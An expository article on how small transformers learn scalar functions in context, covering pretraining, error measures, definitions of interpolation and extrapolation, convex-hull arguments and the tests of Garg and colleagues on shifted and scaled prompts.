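# Interpolation and extrapolation in transformers that learn scalar functions in context

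## How a transformer is trained to learn functions from examples in its prompt

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence and makes a prediction at each position. Today's large language models are transformers, and they can learn a new task from a few worked examples in the prompt, with no change to the model. This ability is called in-context learning, a name that *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning* (2025) credits to Brown and colleagues, whose 2020 paper demonstrated the ability in GPT-3. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, point to an earlier example, a 2001 experiment in which Hochreiter and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of sequence network, to do regression from examples in its input.

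It is hard to tell whether a language model learns a task from the examples in its prompt or only recalls one from its training text. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch on prompts containing only numbers. Much of the later work uses their method.

Here is such a prompt:

(0, 1), (1, 3), (2, 5), 3

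Each pair holds an input and the value of an unknown function at that input. The last number is the query, and the model has to predict the function's value there. If the function is a straight line, it has a slope of 2 and an intercept of 1, so its value at the query is 7.

The three pairs do not determine that answer, though. The function 2x + 1 + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) passes through all three points for every choice of c, and its value at 3 is 7 + 6c. With c = 1, the right answer would be 13. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) makes the general point that for any finite set of examples, many functions agree on all of them and disagree at the query. A prediction therefore depends on both the prompt and an assumption about which functions are likely, and these models get that assumption from their training.

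The function in the example takes one number as input, and the functions in other experiments take a list of twenty. Both kinds are scalar functions because each returns a single number.

### Pretraining, step by step

Pretraining is the stage that sets the model's weights, the millions of adjustable numbers inside it. It repeats one short routine.

1. Sample a function. Garg and colleagues use, among others, linear functions f(x) = w·x of twenty inputs, and draw each of the twenty coefficients in w from a standard Gaussian. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, use polynomials of one input, of degree 1 to 6, and draw every coefficient uniformly between −1 and 1.
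2. Sample the inputs, independently of the function. In these two studies they come from the same kind of distribution as the coefficients.
3. Evaluate the function at each input and write the results out in order: x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), and so on.
4. Have the model predict each function value from the pairs before it and the current input, then adjust the weights slightly to reduce the squared error.

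In symbols, with M for the model and θ for its weights, pretraining looks for

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\Big(M_\theta\big(x_1,f(x_1),\dots,x_i,f(x_i),x_{i+1}\big)-f(x_{i+1})\Big)^2\right]$$

where the expectation runs over random functions and random inputs. The sum makes one prompt do the work of many. At i = 0 the model has no examples at all and can do no better than guess the average value over all functions, which is zero in both studies. At i = 1 it has one pair, and by the end it has k. A single pass through the network yields all these predictions together, so the model practises on every context length up to the maximum. Not everyone trains this way: Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, score only the final query, after the whole list of examples.

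Garg and colleagues run 500,000 of these steps with 64 prompts in each, for a total of 32 million functions. Every prompt is new, so there is little risk of the network memorising a fixed data set, and they switch off dropout, a standard guard against this. Their main model has 9.5 million weights and trains in about seven hours on one graphics card for functions of twenty inputs. They start with easier prompts, which have 11 pairs and only five non-zero input coordinates. Every 2,000 steps they add one coordinate and two pairs, until all twenty coordinates are in use and a prompt holds 41 pairs. Without this warm-up, the loss can stay flat for a long time before it falls, and for fifty inputs it barely moved in the whole run. Naim and colleagues use the same number of steps and batch size, and lengthen their prompts from 11 pairs to 41 in the same way.

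### Two kinds of learning

Two processes in this setup can be called learning. Pretraining slowly changes the weights over half a million steps. When the model reads a prompt, the weights stay fixed, and only the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on its way to an answer, depend on the examples. Zhao describes the examples in a prompt as "temporary training data". Irie and Gershman connect this distinction to an older idea in neural network research, in which slowly learned weights control a second set of fast weights that change with every new input.

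This makes "training data" ambiguous, since it can mean the millions of prompts from pretraining or the three pairs before the query. A reader told that a query lies "outside the training data" cannot tell whether it is larger than the inputs in the prompt or larger than any input used in pretraining. To avoid this confusion, *pretraining* refers here to the slow stage, even though it involves no text and no further training follows, and *context* refers to the set of input-output pairs that precede the query in a prompt.

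### Measuring the error

Researchers usually score the model by mean squared error (MSE), the squared difference between the predicted and true values, averaged over many functions, inputs and prompts. Naim and colleagues average over 100 test functions, with 64 prompts of 41 points for each, and repeat this with five random seeds. For a polynomial of degree n, they leave out the first n + 1 predictions because fewer than n + 1 pairs cannot determine the polynomial, so errors on those predictions would be weak evidence about the model.

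MSE is hard to compare between sets of functions whose values differ in size. For example, if a, b and x are all uniform between −1 and 1, the average squared value of the line a + bx is 1/3 + 1/9, or about 0.44, so a model that always answers zero has an MSE of 0.44. If a and b instead range from −10 to 10, that model's MSE is about 44. An MSE of 4 is therefore nine times the MSE of always answering zero in the first case, but about one eleventh of it in the second.

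The normalised mean squared error, NMSE, corrects for this by dividing the MSE by the average squared target. A model that always answers zero then scores 1 at any scale, and a perfect model scores 0. Garg and colleagues get the same effect by dividing by the number of inputs, d, because the average squared value of their linear functions is exactly d. When the test shifts to larger functions, MSE may rise steeply while NMSE rises slowly towards 1.

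### Classical methods for comparison

A model's error is easier to interpret when compared with the error of a known method that sees the same context. The most important such method is least squares, which picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual values in the context. On the opening prompt, it finds slope 2 and intercept 1 and predicts 7. For polynomials, it fits one coefficient to each power of x, as Hsu and colleagues describe. Least squares is exact, however large the numbers, when the data have no noise, the true function belongs to the family being fitted, and there are enough distinct examples. When there are fewer examples than unknown coefficients, many fits are perfect, and Garg and colleagues use the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

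Nearest neighbours is a much cruder method that averages the values of the context inputs closest to the query. On the opening prompt, the single nearest neighbour of 3 is 2, so the method gives 5; with three neighbours it gives 3. Its prediction can never exceed the largest value in the context. Garg and colleagues include it because attention could plausibly implement it easily, so it helps check whether a trained model does anything more sophisticated. Their model does on linear functions, where it comes close to least squares. They add a third method, for linear functions only, which estimates the coefficients by averaging the products xᵢyᵢ over the context. If the inputs are standard Gaussian, these estimates converge to the true coefficients, but they need many more examples than least squares.

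### Inside the model

The standard model in these studies is a small GPT-2-style transformer with 12 layers and 8 attention heads. A learned linear map first turns each number, or list of numbers, into a vector of length 256. Garg and colleagues alternate inputs and values in the prompt, padding each value with zeros to match the length of an input. Theoretical papers often put each input and its value together in one column instead, with a zero in place of the query's value.

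**Attention** moves information between positions. At each position the network computes three vectors: a query vector q (not to be confused with the query input), a key k and a value v. The position being updated compares its own q with the key of every position up to and including itself. A mask blocks later positions, which would otherwise give away the answers. The comparison produces scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

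$$a_j=\frac{\exp(q^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_r \exp(q^\top k_r/\sqrt{d_h})},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here d_h is the length of the vectors q and k. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the v's. Suppose a head used the raw function values 1, 3 and 5 from the opening prompt as its v's and gave them scores of 0, 1 and 2. The weights would be 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and the output would be 4.15. No scores could raise the output above 5. A whole transformer does not have this limit, because its v's are learned transformations of the data and later layers process them further.

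**Linear attention** leaves out the softmax, so the scores multiply the v's directly and may be negative or very large. It is easier to analyse. Letey (2025), in *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention*, works out what one such layer computes on linear functions. For functions y = wx of a single input, the prediction at a query x is approximately

$$\hat y=\Gamma\, x\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i y_i$$

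where Γ is a number that pretraining sets. Take the context (1, 2), (2, 4) and the query 3. Least squares divides the sum of products, 10, by the sum of squared inputs, 5, to get a slope of 2 and a prediction of 6. The linear layer agrees if Γ is 0.4, which is one divided by the average squared input. Letey's analysis gives the same recipe in general: the layer is right when Γ is the inverse of the inputs' covariance.

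But Γ is a fixed weight that does not change with the prompt. Given the context (10, 20), (20, 40), from the same function, the same layer predicts 600 at the query 3. Least squares still predicts 6, because it computes its divisor from the context. This example shows how a procedure can match least squares on familiar inputs but differ from it on others. Deeper models can compute an answer in other ways and need not fail like this one.

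**The residual stream** is the running vector that each position carries through the network. A layer adds to it and does not overwrite it. In the form that Naim and colleagues describe, a layer takes the stream X and computes

$$\tilde X = X+\mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(X)),\qquad X_{\text{next}}=\tilde X+\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\tilde X))$$

MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. LN is **layer normalisation**, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned rescaling and shift. The first two operations turn both (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) into about (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so normalisation discards overall size. Inside a layer this loss is only partial, because the layer also passes the un-normalised X forward.

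After the last layer, most of these models normalise once more, this time with no residual connection around the normalisation. A **linear readout** then takes the dot product of the normalised vector at the query position and a learned vector to give a single number, the prediction. Predictions can flatten at finite levels, called boundary values, even as the true function keeps growing. Naim and colleagues attribute these boundary values partly to the final normalisation.

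### Why researchers use synthetic functions

Researchers use simple functions, such as straight lines, because they make the experiment easier to control. Once a context contains enough pairs, the correct answer is known exactly, so any error comes from the model rather than from ambiguity in the question. The experimenter also chooses the distributions of functions and inputs, and can widen one while holding the other fixed, which Naim and colleagues give as a reason for working with polynomials. Letey uses this control to limit pretraining to a fixed number of functions and compare a model's error on those with its error on new ones.

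The drawback of this setup is that it is far from how transformers are ordinarily used. Naim and colleagues concede that their functions leave out much of the complexity of language tasks, and Garg and colleagues leave open how far language models learn from their prompts in the same way.

Even in this controlled setting, the choice of distribution affects what an experimenter can claim about extrapolation. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, pretrained models on uniform distributions because the smallest and largest possible training values are then known exactly. The Gaussian distributions used by Garg and colleagues are unbounded, so a very large input is improbable but never impossible, and whether it counts as outside the pretraining range depends on the cutoff one chooses.

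## What counts as interpolation and what counts as extrapolation

Interpolation usually means estimating a value between known data points, and extrapolation means estimating one beyond them. A transformer that learns in context has two bodies of data behind each prediction, the context and the pretraining prompts, and the pretraining prompts vary in their functions as well as their inputs. The same prediction can therefore be interpolation in one respect and extrapolation in another. Four questions keep these respects apart:

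1. Does the query lie inside the context range, between the smallest and the largest input in the prompt?
2. Does the query lie inside the pretraining input range, the set of inputs the model could meet during pretraining?
3. Does the function lie inside the pretraining function range? If pretraining used lines a + bx with a and b between −5 and 5, a new line is inside when both its coefficients are between those limits.
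4. Does the function belong to a family that pretraining included, such as straight lines or decision trees?

### Fresh samples and shifted distributions

When a function's coefficients are drawn from a continuous range, even the easiest test almost always uses functions the model has not seen before. Whether the exact function is new therefore doesn't determine whether a test measures interpolation or extrapolation. A model that is accurate on new functions and inputs drawn from the pretraining distributions shows ordinary generalisation, but it may still be unable to extrapolate.

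Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested interpolation and extrapolation separately. They used linear functions of ten inputs whose coefficient vectors have length 1, so each function is a point on a sphere. They drew pretraining functions only from a cap, the part of the sphere within a chosen angle of a fixed direction, and test functions from the whole sphere. Models pretrained on caps narrower than about 120 degrees predicted new functions from inside the cap well but did worse outside it. With wider caps, the error was low over the whole sphere.

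Researchers often describe such tests as distribution shifts. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) sorts them into task, covariate and query shifts. In a task shift, the test functions follow a new distribution. In a covariate shift, the test inputs do. In a query shift, the query follows a different distribution from the context inputs. A task shift can mean larger coefficients or a new family of functions, so the term covers two of the four questions. A distribution can also change without any value leaving the pretraining range. If inputs are uniform between −5 and 5 in pretraining and between −1 and 1 at test time, that is a covariate shift, but any of the test inputs could have appeared in pretraining.

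### Five test cases

Suppose that pretraining uses only straight lines whose two coefficients are between −5 and 5, and that inputs are also between −5 and 5 unless the table gives other limits.

| Function, context and query | Inside context range? | Inside pretraining input range? | Inside pretraining function range? | Family seen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x + 1, context within [−1, 1], query 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
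| 2x + 1, context spread over [7, 9], query 8 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 2x + 1, pretraining inputs only in [−5, −2] and [2, 5], context from both, query 0 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 9x, context spread over [−5, 5], query 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| x², context spread over [−5, 5], query 2 | yes | yes | no | no |

The query 3 and each number in the context are ordinary inputs for this model, but the prompt as a whole is very unusual. If pretraining draws inputs uniformly, the chance that 40 inputs all land between −1 and 1 is 0.2⁴⁰, or about one in 10²⁸.

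The situation is reversed when the context inputs lie in [7, 9] and the query is 8. The answer, 17, lies between the values on either side, so even nearest neighbours would come close to it. But pretraining included no inputs as large as 7, so it did not test how the network handles them.

The pretraining input range has to be a set, not just a pair of limits, because it can have a gap. Zero lies between −5 and 5, but no pretraining prompt in that example could contain it. The sphere experiment has a similar gap among its functions. Every pretraining function had a coefficient vector of length exactly 1, so none came from inside the sphere. Goddard and colleagues tested functions with shorter vectors and found that models pretrained on caps of about 45 degrees or more predicted these accurately too, so a gap in the pretraining range does not always lead to failure.

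A function's values can also be larger than any possible in pretraining, where the maximum is 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. The steep line 9x has the value 18 at the query 2, but 36 at the query 4. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* used this line as a test, along with 40x + 40, which is already above 30 at an input of zero. All of these inputs are within the pretraining range, so looking only at the inputs would not reveal that some of the values are outside it.

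Whether a function family counts as new depends partly on how the families are described. A straight line is also a quadratic whose x² coefficient is zero, so pretraining on quadratics includes functions very close to lines, though almost surely no exact line. Whether lines then count as a new family is a matter of convention, and a report of such a test should state the convention used.

Being inside a range does not guarantee accuracy either. *In-Context Learning of Linear Systems* (2024) proves error bounds for a related problem but notes that, even for tasks that pretraining could produce, the bound applies to the average error and not to each case. The average error can therefore be low even when errors are large in rare regions. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* found that accuracy was better over intervals that held a larger share of the pretraining examples.

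### One input: how often a fresh query falls outside the context

In the standard set-up, the query comes from the same distribution as the context inputs and is independent of them. This is enough to calculate how often the query falls outside their range.

Take k context inputs and one query, and sort all k + 1 numbers by size. Since they all come from one continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and the query is equally likely to take each of the k + 1 places. It falls outside the context range only if it is the smallest or the largest. Hence

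$$P(\text{query outside context range})=\frac{2}{k+1}$$

The result is the same for uniform, Gaussian or any other continuous input distribution. The probability is 50% with three examples, 18% with ten and about 5% with 40.

A query that falls outside the range of the context inputs is usually only slightly outside it. If the k context inputs and the query are drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, the average gap between neighbouring points is 2/(k + 2). At k = 40, a query outside the range is therefore about 0.05 from the nearest context input on average. For Gaussian inputs, the average distance is larger, about 0.4 standard deviations, because the points are sparser towards the extremes.

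Pretraining gives the model some practice at this mild kind of extrapolation. Over a prompt with predictions at k = 1 to 40, the probabilities 2/(k + 1) add up to 6.6, so about one query in six lies outside the range of the examples before it. Most of these queries come early in the prompt, when there are few examples. An ordinary test score also includes them, but it gives almost no evidence about how the model handles a query at 3 after 40 inputs between −1 and 1.

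### Many inputs: the convex hull

When a model has several inputs, a case can lie outside the training data even if the data covers each input value separately. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2022) gives the example of a medical model trained on patients aged 25 to 60, among whom the Hispanic patients are all aged 30 to 40. The training data includes Hispanic patients and covers age 50, but a 50-year-old Hispanic patient lies outside it.

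The usual way to capture this is the **convex hull**, the set of all weighted averages of the data points, with weights that are non-negative and sum to 1:

$$\text{Hull}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\Big\{\sum_i \lambda_i x_i \;:\; \lambda_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i\lambda_i=1\Big\}$$

When the function takes one input, the hull of the context is the context range. When it takes two, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the context points. For example, the hull of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) is a triangle, and the point (0.8, 0.8) is outside it although both its coordinates lie between 0 and 1.

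In high dimensions the hull of a modest number of points leaves out nearly everything. Take 40 standard Gaussian points in 20 dimensions, which matches the longest contexts that Garg and colleagues used for linear functions. The origin is the centre of the distribution, so it ought to be the easiest point to enclose. It is outside the hull exactly when all the points lie on one side of some plane through the origin. Wendel's theorem, which Kabluchko and Zaporozhets (2017), in *Absorption probabilities for Gaussian polytopes, and regular spherical simplices*, extend to points other than the origin, gives the probability of this for n points in d dimensions:

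$$P(\text{origin outside hull})=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{i}$$

The formula depends on the symmetry of the Gaussian distribution. A point is as likely to be at x as at −x, so one can fix n lines through the origin and toss a coin for each line to decide which side of the origin its point is on. The theorem gives the number of outcomes in which all the points lie on the same side of some plane through the origin. In one dimension, with heads meaning positive, these outcomes are all heads and all tails. Their total probability is 2/2ⁿ, which matches the formula.

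For n = 40 and d = 20, the sum covers the first 20 of the 40 binomial coefficients C(39, k). These coefficients are symmetric and total 2³⁹, so the first 20 add up to half of that, and the probability is exactly 1/2. The probability is also 1/2 whenever there are twice as many points as dimensions. MathPages' *N Points On Sphere all in One Hemisphere* gives the cases of four points on a circle and six on an ordinary sphere.

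The convex hull of the context points is far less likely to contain a fresh query than to contain the origin. A query's typical distance from the origin is √20, or about 4.5. For the hull to contain the query, at least one context point must extend at least as far in the query's direction, and a context point's component in any fixed direction is a standard Gaussian variable. Averaged over queries, the probability that a given context point extends far enough is about 0.012%. With 40 points, the chance that the hull contains the query is therefore below 0.5%.

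### Is learning in high dimensions always extrapolation?

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation as a new sample falling in the convex hull of the training data. For points drawn uniformly from a ball, a theorem of Bárány and Füredi implies that, as the dimension d grows, the number of samples must exceed roughly 2^(d/2)/d before a new one is likely to fall inside the hull. At 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion samples.

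Balestriero and colleagues argue that this can also hold for real data such as images, which vary in fewer ways than they have pixels, because a low intrinsic dimension does not help if the data curve through many dimensions. In their simulations, the number of samples needed grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat subspace containing the data, even when the data lay along a one-dimensional curve. They also studied an image network that internally represents each picture as 512 numbers. When they picked 10 of these numbers at random, 90% to 95% of test images lay inside the hull of the training images, depending on the data set. With 30 numbers, the share fell to between 0% and 14%.

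They conclude that current models nearly always extrapolate and that, since these models perform well, the hull is a poor guide to performance. By the hull criterion, practically every query in the twenty-input experiments is an extrapolation, including those in the ordinary test, where the transformer comes close to least squares. In another test, Garg and colleagues put all context inputs in one orthant, a region where each coordinate keeps a fixed sign, and the query almost always in a different one. This test departs much further from pretraining, but the hull criterion classifies nearly the same share of its queries as extrapolation.

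In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) disputes the first conclusion. He compressed the last hidden layer of image classifiers from 128 numbers to between 2 and 16 with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input from a shorter code. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in these short codes nearly all test images lay inside the hull of the training images. He argues that the networks do interpolate, in a space where the hull is not too small to contain new images.

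The two results are compatible because hull membership depends on the coordinates. This is true even without a neural network. If the context inputs are 0, 1 and 2, the query 1.5 is inside their range. But when least squares fits a quadratic, it represents each input x as the pair (x, x²). These pairs lie on a parabola, and no point on a parabola is a weighted average of other points on it. The query's pair, (1.5, 2.25), is therefore outside the hull of the context pairs, even though the prediction problem is the same.

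Hull membership is also binary. In the 16-number codes, about half the test images were outside the hull, which let Bonnasse-Gahot compare membership with distance to the nearest training image. Distance predicted errors better. Images near the training data tended to be classified correctly even if they were outside the hull, while those farther away were more likely to be misclassified even if they were inside. Yousefzadeh and Cao keep the hull-based definition but argue for reporting how far outside the hull a sample lies and in which direction. They add that a sample outside the hull may still come from the training distribution, as the Gaussian queries above do.

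*Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) uses another measure, based on the affine hull, in which the weights still sum to 1 but can be negative. Weights that are larger in absolute value indicate further extrapolation. With context inputs 0 and 1, the query 3 needs weights −2 and 3, since −2 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3. If the function is a straight line, applying the same weights to the two context values gives its exact value at the query, even though 3 is far outside the context range. For example, if the values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 3, the value at 3 is −2 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 7.

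### When the context determines the answer

Extrapolation is well posed when the family of functions is known and the context singles out one member of it. Two points with distinct inputs determine a straight line, and n + 1 determine a polynomial of degree at most n. If two such polynomials agree at n + 1 distinct inputs, their difference is zero at all of them, and a non-zero polynomial of degree at most n cannot have that many zeros. The two polynomials are therefore identical and agree at every query, however distant. Statisticians call a function identifiable when the data determine it in this way. Naim and colleagues base their strictest standard of in-context learning on identifiability. The standard requires a model to be accurate given any context that determines the function, whatever the input distribution.

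For a linear function w·x with a d-dimensional input x, d linearly independent examples determine all the coefficients. Fewer examples still determine the answer to some queries. Ten independent examples in 20 dimensions fix the function's value at every linear combination of their inputs, because that value is the same combination of the known outputs. They give no information about the answer to a query orthogonal to all ten inputs. The best prediction there is the posterior mean, an average over the functions that remain possible, which is zero for Gaussian coefficients centred on zero.

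Without a known family of functions, interpolation is not well posed either. The cubics 2x + 1 + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) fit the opening prompt as well as the line does. They differ from the line by 6c at the query 3 and by 0.375c at 0.5, which is inside the context range. The uncertainty is smaller between the context points, but it is unbounded unless something limits c.

Some well-posed predictions are harder than others. If a quadratic's values at −1, 0 and 1 are known, its value at 0.5 is their sum with weights −0.125, 0.75 and 0.375. At 3, the weights are 3, −8 and 6. An error of 0.01 in the middle value therefore shifts the prediction by 0.0075 at 0.5 and by 0.08 at 3. Least squares on noiseless data has almost no such errors to magnify, but a transformer computes approximately, so we should expect it to lose some accuracy far from the context even if its method is right.

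The condition that the family is known is also hard to apply to a model. An experimenter who draws slopes between −5 and 5 knows that the family is straight lines, and least squares assumes this. The model learns the family from its pretraining prompts, which fit a narrower family equally well, straight lines with slopes between −5 and 5.

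## Linear functions of twenty inputs: the tests of Garg and colleagues

A transformer pretrained on linear functions may have learned least squares, or a procedure that agrees with least squares only on prompts like those used in pretraining. Measuring its accuracy on such prompts can't distinguish the two. Garg and colleagues therefore tested their main model, pretrained on Gaussian inputs and coefficients, on prompts that differ from the pretraining prompts in known ways. Much of the later argument about extrapolation in this setting goes back to their results.

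### Accuracy on familiar prompts

With 20 noiseless examples, least squares has zero error and the transformer has an NMSE of 0.02. With 40 examples, the transformer's NMSE falls to 0.0006, so its typical error is about 2.4% of the typical size of the answer. Nearest neighbours and the averaging method do much worse.

If the model only stored the coefficient vectors from pretraining and picked the one that best fit the context, its error would be much higher. Garg and colleagues estimated that, for a new random function, the best of 32 million random vectors gives an average NMSE of 0.216, hundreds of times the model's error. They also pretrained a model on only 10,000 different functions. Picking the best of 10,000 stored vectors would give an average NMSE of 0.505, but this model was nearly as accurate as the main one.

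This rules out a simple lookup of functions, but it does not show how much the model relies on familiar inputs. All the pretraining inputs came from a single distribution, and a procedure can work for every linear function yet still depend on inputs of the usual size, as the linear-attention layer described earlier does.

Garg and colleagues also kept the context fixed and computed the gradient of the prediction with respect to the query. For a true linear function w·x, this gradient is w. With 20 or more examples, the model's gradient pointed almost exactly along w. With fewer, it pointed along the part of w that the context determines. This comparison measures only the gradient's direction, so it doesn't show that the model has the right slope.

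When Garg and colleagues scaled up the query without changing the context, the error changed little up to a factor of 2 and then grew slowly. It also changed little when they shrank the query by a factor of up to 16. The second result may be weaker than it looks, because if they also divided the squared error by 20 in that test, a model that always answered zero would score only 0.004 at the smallest scale.

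### Sorting the shifted prompts

The paper's section on these tests is titled "Extrapolating beyond the training distribution". Gaussian distributions have no outer limit, so the table below shows whether inputs and functions are typical of pretraining, not just possible. Even in the ordinary test, nearly every fresh query lies outside the convex hull of the context inputs, so the first column of answers compares the query with those inputs instead of using the hull.

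| Test | Query like the context inputs? | Inputs typical of pretraining? | Function typical of pretraining? | Family seen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query doubled | no | context only | yes | yes |
| Context in one orthant | no | singly, but not together | yes | yes |
| Query orthogonal to context | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Query repeats an example | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Inputs from a 10-dimensional subspace | yes | no | yes | yes |
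| Skewed covariance | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Inputs multiplied by 3 or 1/3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Coefficients multiplied by 3 or 1/3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Noisy labels | yes | yes | yes | not exactly |

In the orthant test, where the context inputs all share one pattern of signs, the model's error was 0.062 with 20 examples and 0.004 with 40. The error with 40 examples is small, and far below what a method based on nearby examples would have produced, but it is about seven times the model's ordinary error, although Garg and colleagues describe the model as unaffected by the mismatch. Their code also contains a harsher version, with the query always in the opposite orthant, but they left it out of their standard evaluations.

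Two of the tests check how well the model uses the information in the context. When the query repeats an example, the answer is already in the prompt, and the model's error was 0.001 with 10 examples and 0.0005 with 40. When the query is orthogonal to every context input, the best prediction is zero. The model predicted close to zero, and its NMSE was about 1, the best possible score in this test.

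For the subspace test, Garg and colleagues drew all inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace, so that 10 examples determine every answer. The errors were 0.036 with 10 examples, 0.0014 with 20 and 0.00057 with 40. After the 10th example, each new input is a combination of earlier ones, which happens only after the 20th in an ordinary prompt. The model did not count the repeated information twice, as a crude method might. The warm-up stage of pretraining had included prompts whose inputs had only some non-zero coordinates, which could have helped, but models trained without the warm-up did about as well in most tests.

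The skewed test stretches the inputs in some directions and squeezes them in others. The variance in the i-th direction is proportional to 1/i². At the usual average squared length, the standard deviation is about 3.5 in the widest direction and 0.18 in the narrowest. The model matched least squares up to 10 examples. After that, the model's error levelled off, while the error of least squares continued to fall to zero. The model's error was still less than half that of nearest neighbours in most cases.

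Tests with noisy labels gave perhaps the best evidence that the model had learned something close to least squares. With about as many noisy examples as unknown coefficients, least squares fits the noise exactly and its predictions get worse, then improve again with more examples. The transformer's error had the same peak near 20 examples. A method designed for noisy data would avoid the peak by keeping the coefficients small, but the model had seen only noiseless data in pretraining. This shared weakness is stronger evidence than accuracy on easy prompts, which many methods could match.

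### The scaled prompts and how to read their errors

In all of these tests except the one with a longer or shorter query, Garg and colleagues kept the average squared length of the inputs at its pretraining value, to avoid mixing the effect of scale with the effect being tested. They tested scale separately by multiplying either all the inputs or all the coefficients by 1/3, 1/2, 2 or 3. With 40 examples, the error was 0.58 when the inputs were tripled and 0.0278 when the coefficients were tripled.

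To interpret these numbers, one needs to know what they were divided by. The answer is in the code, which Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) released under the name *in context learning*. It divides the squared error by 20 in every linear test, including the scaled ones. But tripling the inputs makes the average squared answer nine times as large, so a model that always answers zero would score 9 there and not 1. At a scale of 1/3 it would score 1/9. Dividing the published errors by these values gives the true NMSE:

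| Change to the prompt | Published error | Always answering zero | NMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0006 | 1 | 0.0006 |
| inputs × 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 2.7 |
| inputs × 1/2 | 0.013 | 0.25 | 0.052 |
| inputs × 2 | 0.043 | 4 | 0.011 |
| inputs × 3 | 0.58 | 9 | 0.064 |
| coefficients × 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| coefficients × 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.25 | 0.0032 |
| coefficients × 2 | 0.0016 | 4 | 0.0004 |
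| coefficients × 3 | 0.0278 | 9 | 0.0031 |

The correction changes which failure looks worst. With tripled inputs, the model's typical error is about a quarter of the typical answer, so its answers are poor but still useful. With inputs at a third of their usual size, the model does worse than it would by always answering zero.

The small inputs on which the model fails are rare in pretraining. They lie near the centre of the Gaussian distribution, but in twenty dimensions almost no inputs fall there. An input's length is typically 4.5, and 99% of inputs have lengths between 2.7 and 6.3. Dividing by three reduces the typical length to 1.5. Only about three in ten million pretraining inputs are that short, so a prompt with 40 of them would essentially never occur.

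The size of the function values cannot explain the failures either. Tripling the inputs or the coefficients triples those values, so the two tests have the same distribution of answers. Yet the error is about 20 times as large when the inputs are tripled as when the coefficients are. With a scale of 1/3 instead of 3, the ratio is about 250. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* reports a similar division in a simplified transformer, which tolerates several kinds of shift but not a shift in the inputs.

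### Did the model learn linear regression?

Garg and colleagues conclude that their model "has indeed learnt to perform linear regression to some generality". The subspace, noise and orthogonal-query tests support this, because a cruder method would probably have failed at least one of them. The scaling results count against any stronger claim, because least squares is equally accurate at every scale, and a model that ran it would have an NMSE near 0.0006 in every row of the scaling table.

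The other tests could not have revealed this weakness, because they change the directions of the inputs, the relation between context and query, or the labels, but keep the typical input length the same as in pretraining. The skewed covariance test comes closest to a change of scale, since it makes inputs unusually long in one direction and short in many others. It is also the test on which the model did worse than least squares.

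Garg and colleagues compared models with 0.2, 1.2 and 9.5 million weights, training three copies of each from different random starting points. In the orthant and skewed tests, the larger models usually had considerably lower errors. When the inputs were scaled, there was no clear trend with size, and copies of the same model differed a lot, even on functions of only ten inputs. The exact values 0.58 and 0.30 should therefore be treated with caution. The variation between copies suggests that pretraining hardly constrains what the network does with inputs of unusual length.

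### Sparse functions, decision trees and small networks

The paper is also well known for showing that transformers can learn more complicated functions in context. Garg and colleagues pretrained a separate model for each of three families, all with twenty inputs:

- **Sparse linear functions** have only three non-zero coefficients. With 10 examples the transformer's error was 0.09, close to the 0.08 of Lasso, a classical method that favours fits with few non-zero coefficients. Ordinary least squares cannot exploit the sparsity and does worse.
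- **Decision trees** of depth 4 check the signs of up to four inputs in turn and then return a stored value. With 100 examples the transformer scored 0.12, against 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used tree-fitting method. XGBoost improved to 0.31 when it received only the signs of the inputs, which are all that matter for these trees.
- **Two-layer neural networks** with 100 hidden units were the hardest to compare with an exact answer. The transformer and a network of the same shape, trained on the examples in the prompt, both scored 0.17 with 100 examples.

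These results are for new functions and inputs drawn from the pretraining distribution. They show that in-context learning is not limited to linear functions, but they are not evidence of extrapolation.

The only exception is a test in which the model pretrained on neural networks had to predict linear functions. Its error was 0.34 with 20 examples, 0.05 with 50 and 0.01 with 100. A small network trained on the same examples reached 0.003 with 100, and least squares is exact with only 20. Whether linear functions count as a new family here is again a matter of convention. A network with two hidden units can represent any linear function exactly, since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, but random sampling would almost surely never produce such a network.

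Naim and colleagues later filled part of this gap by testing nonlinear functions of several inputs. They found that models that were nearly perfect in distribution became much worse when the inputs or the functions shifted.

### Moving the inputs away from zero

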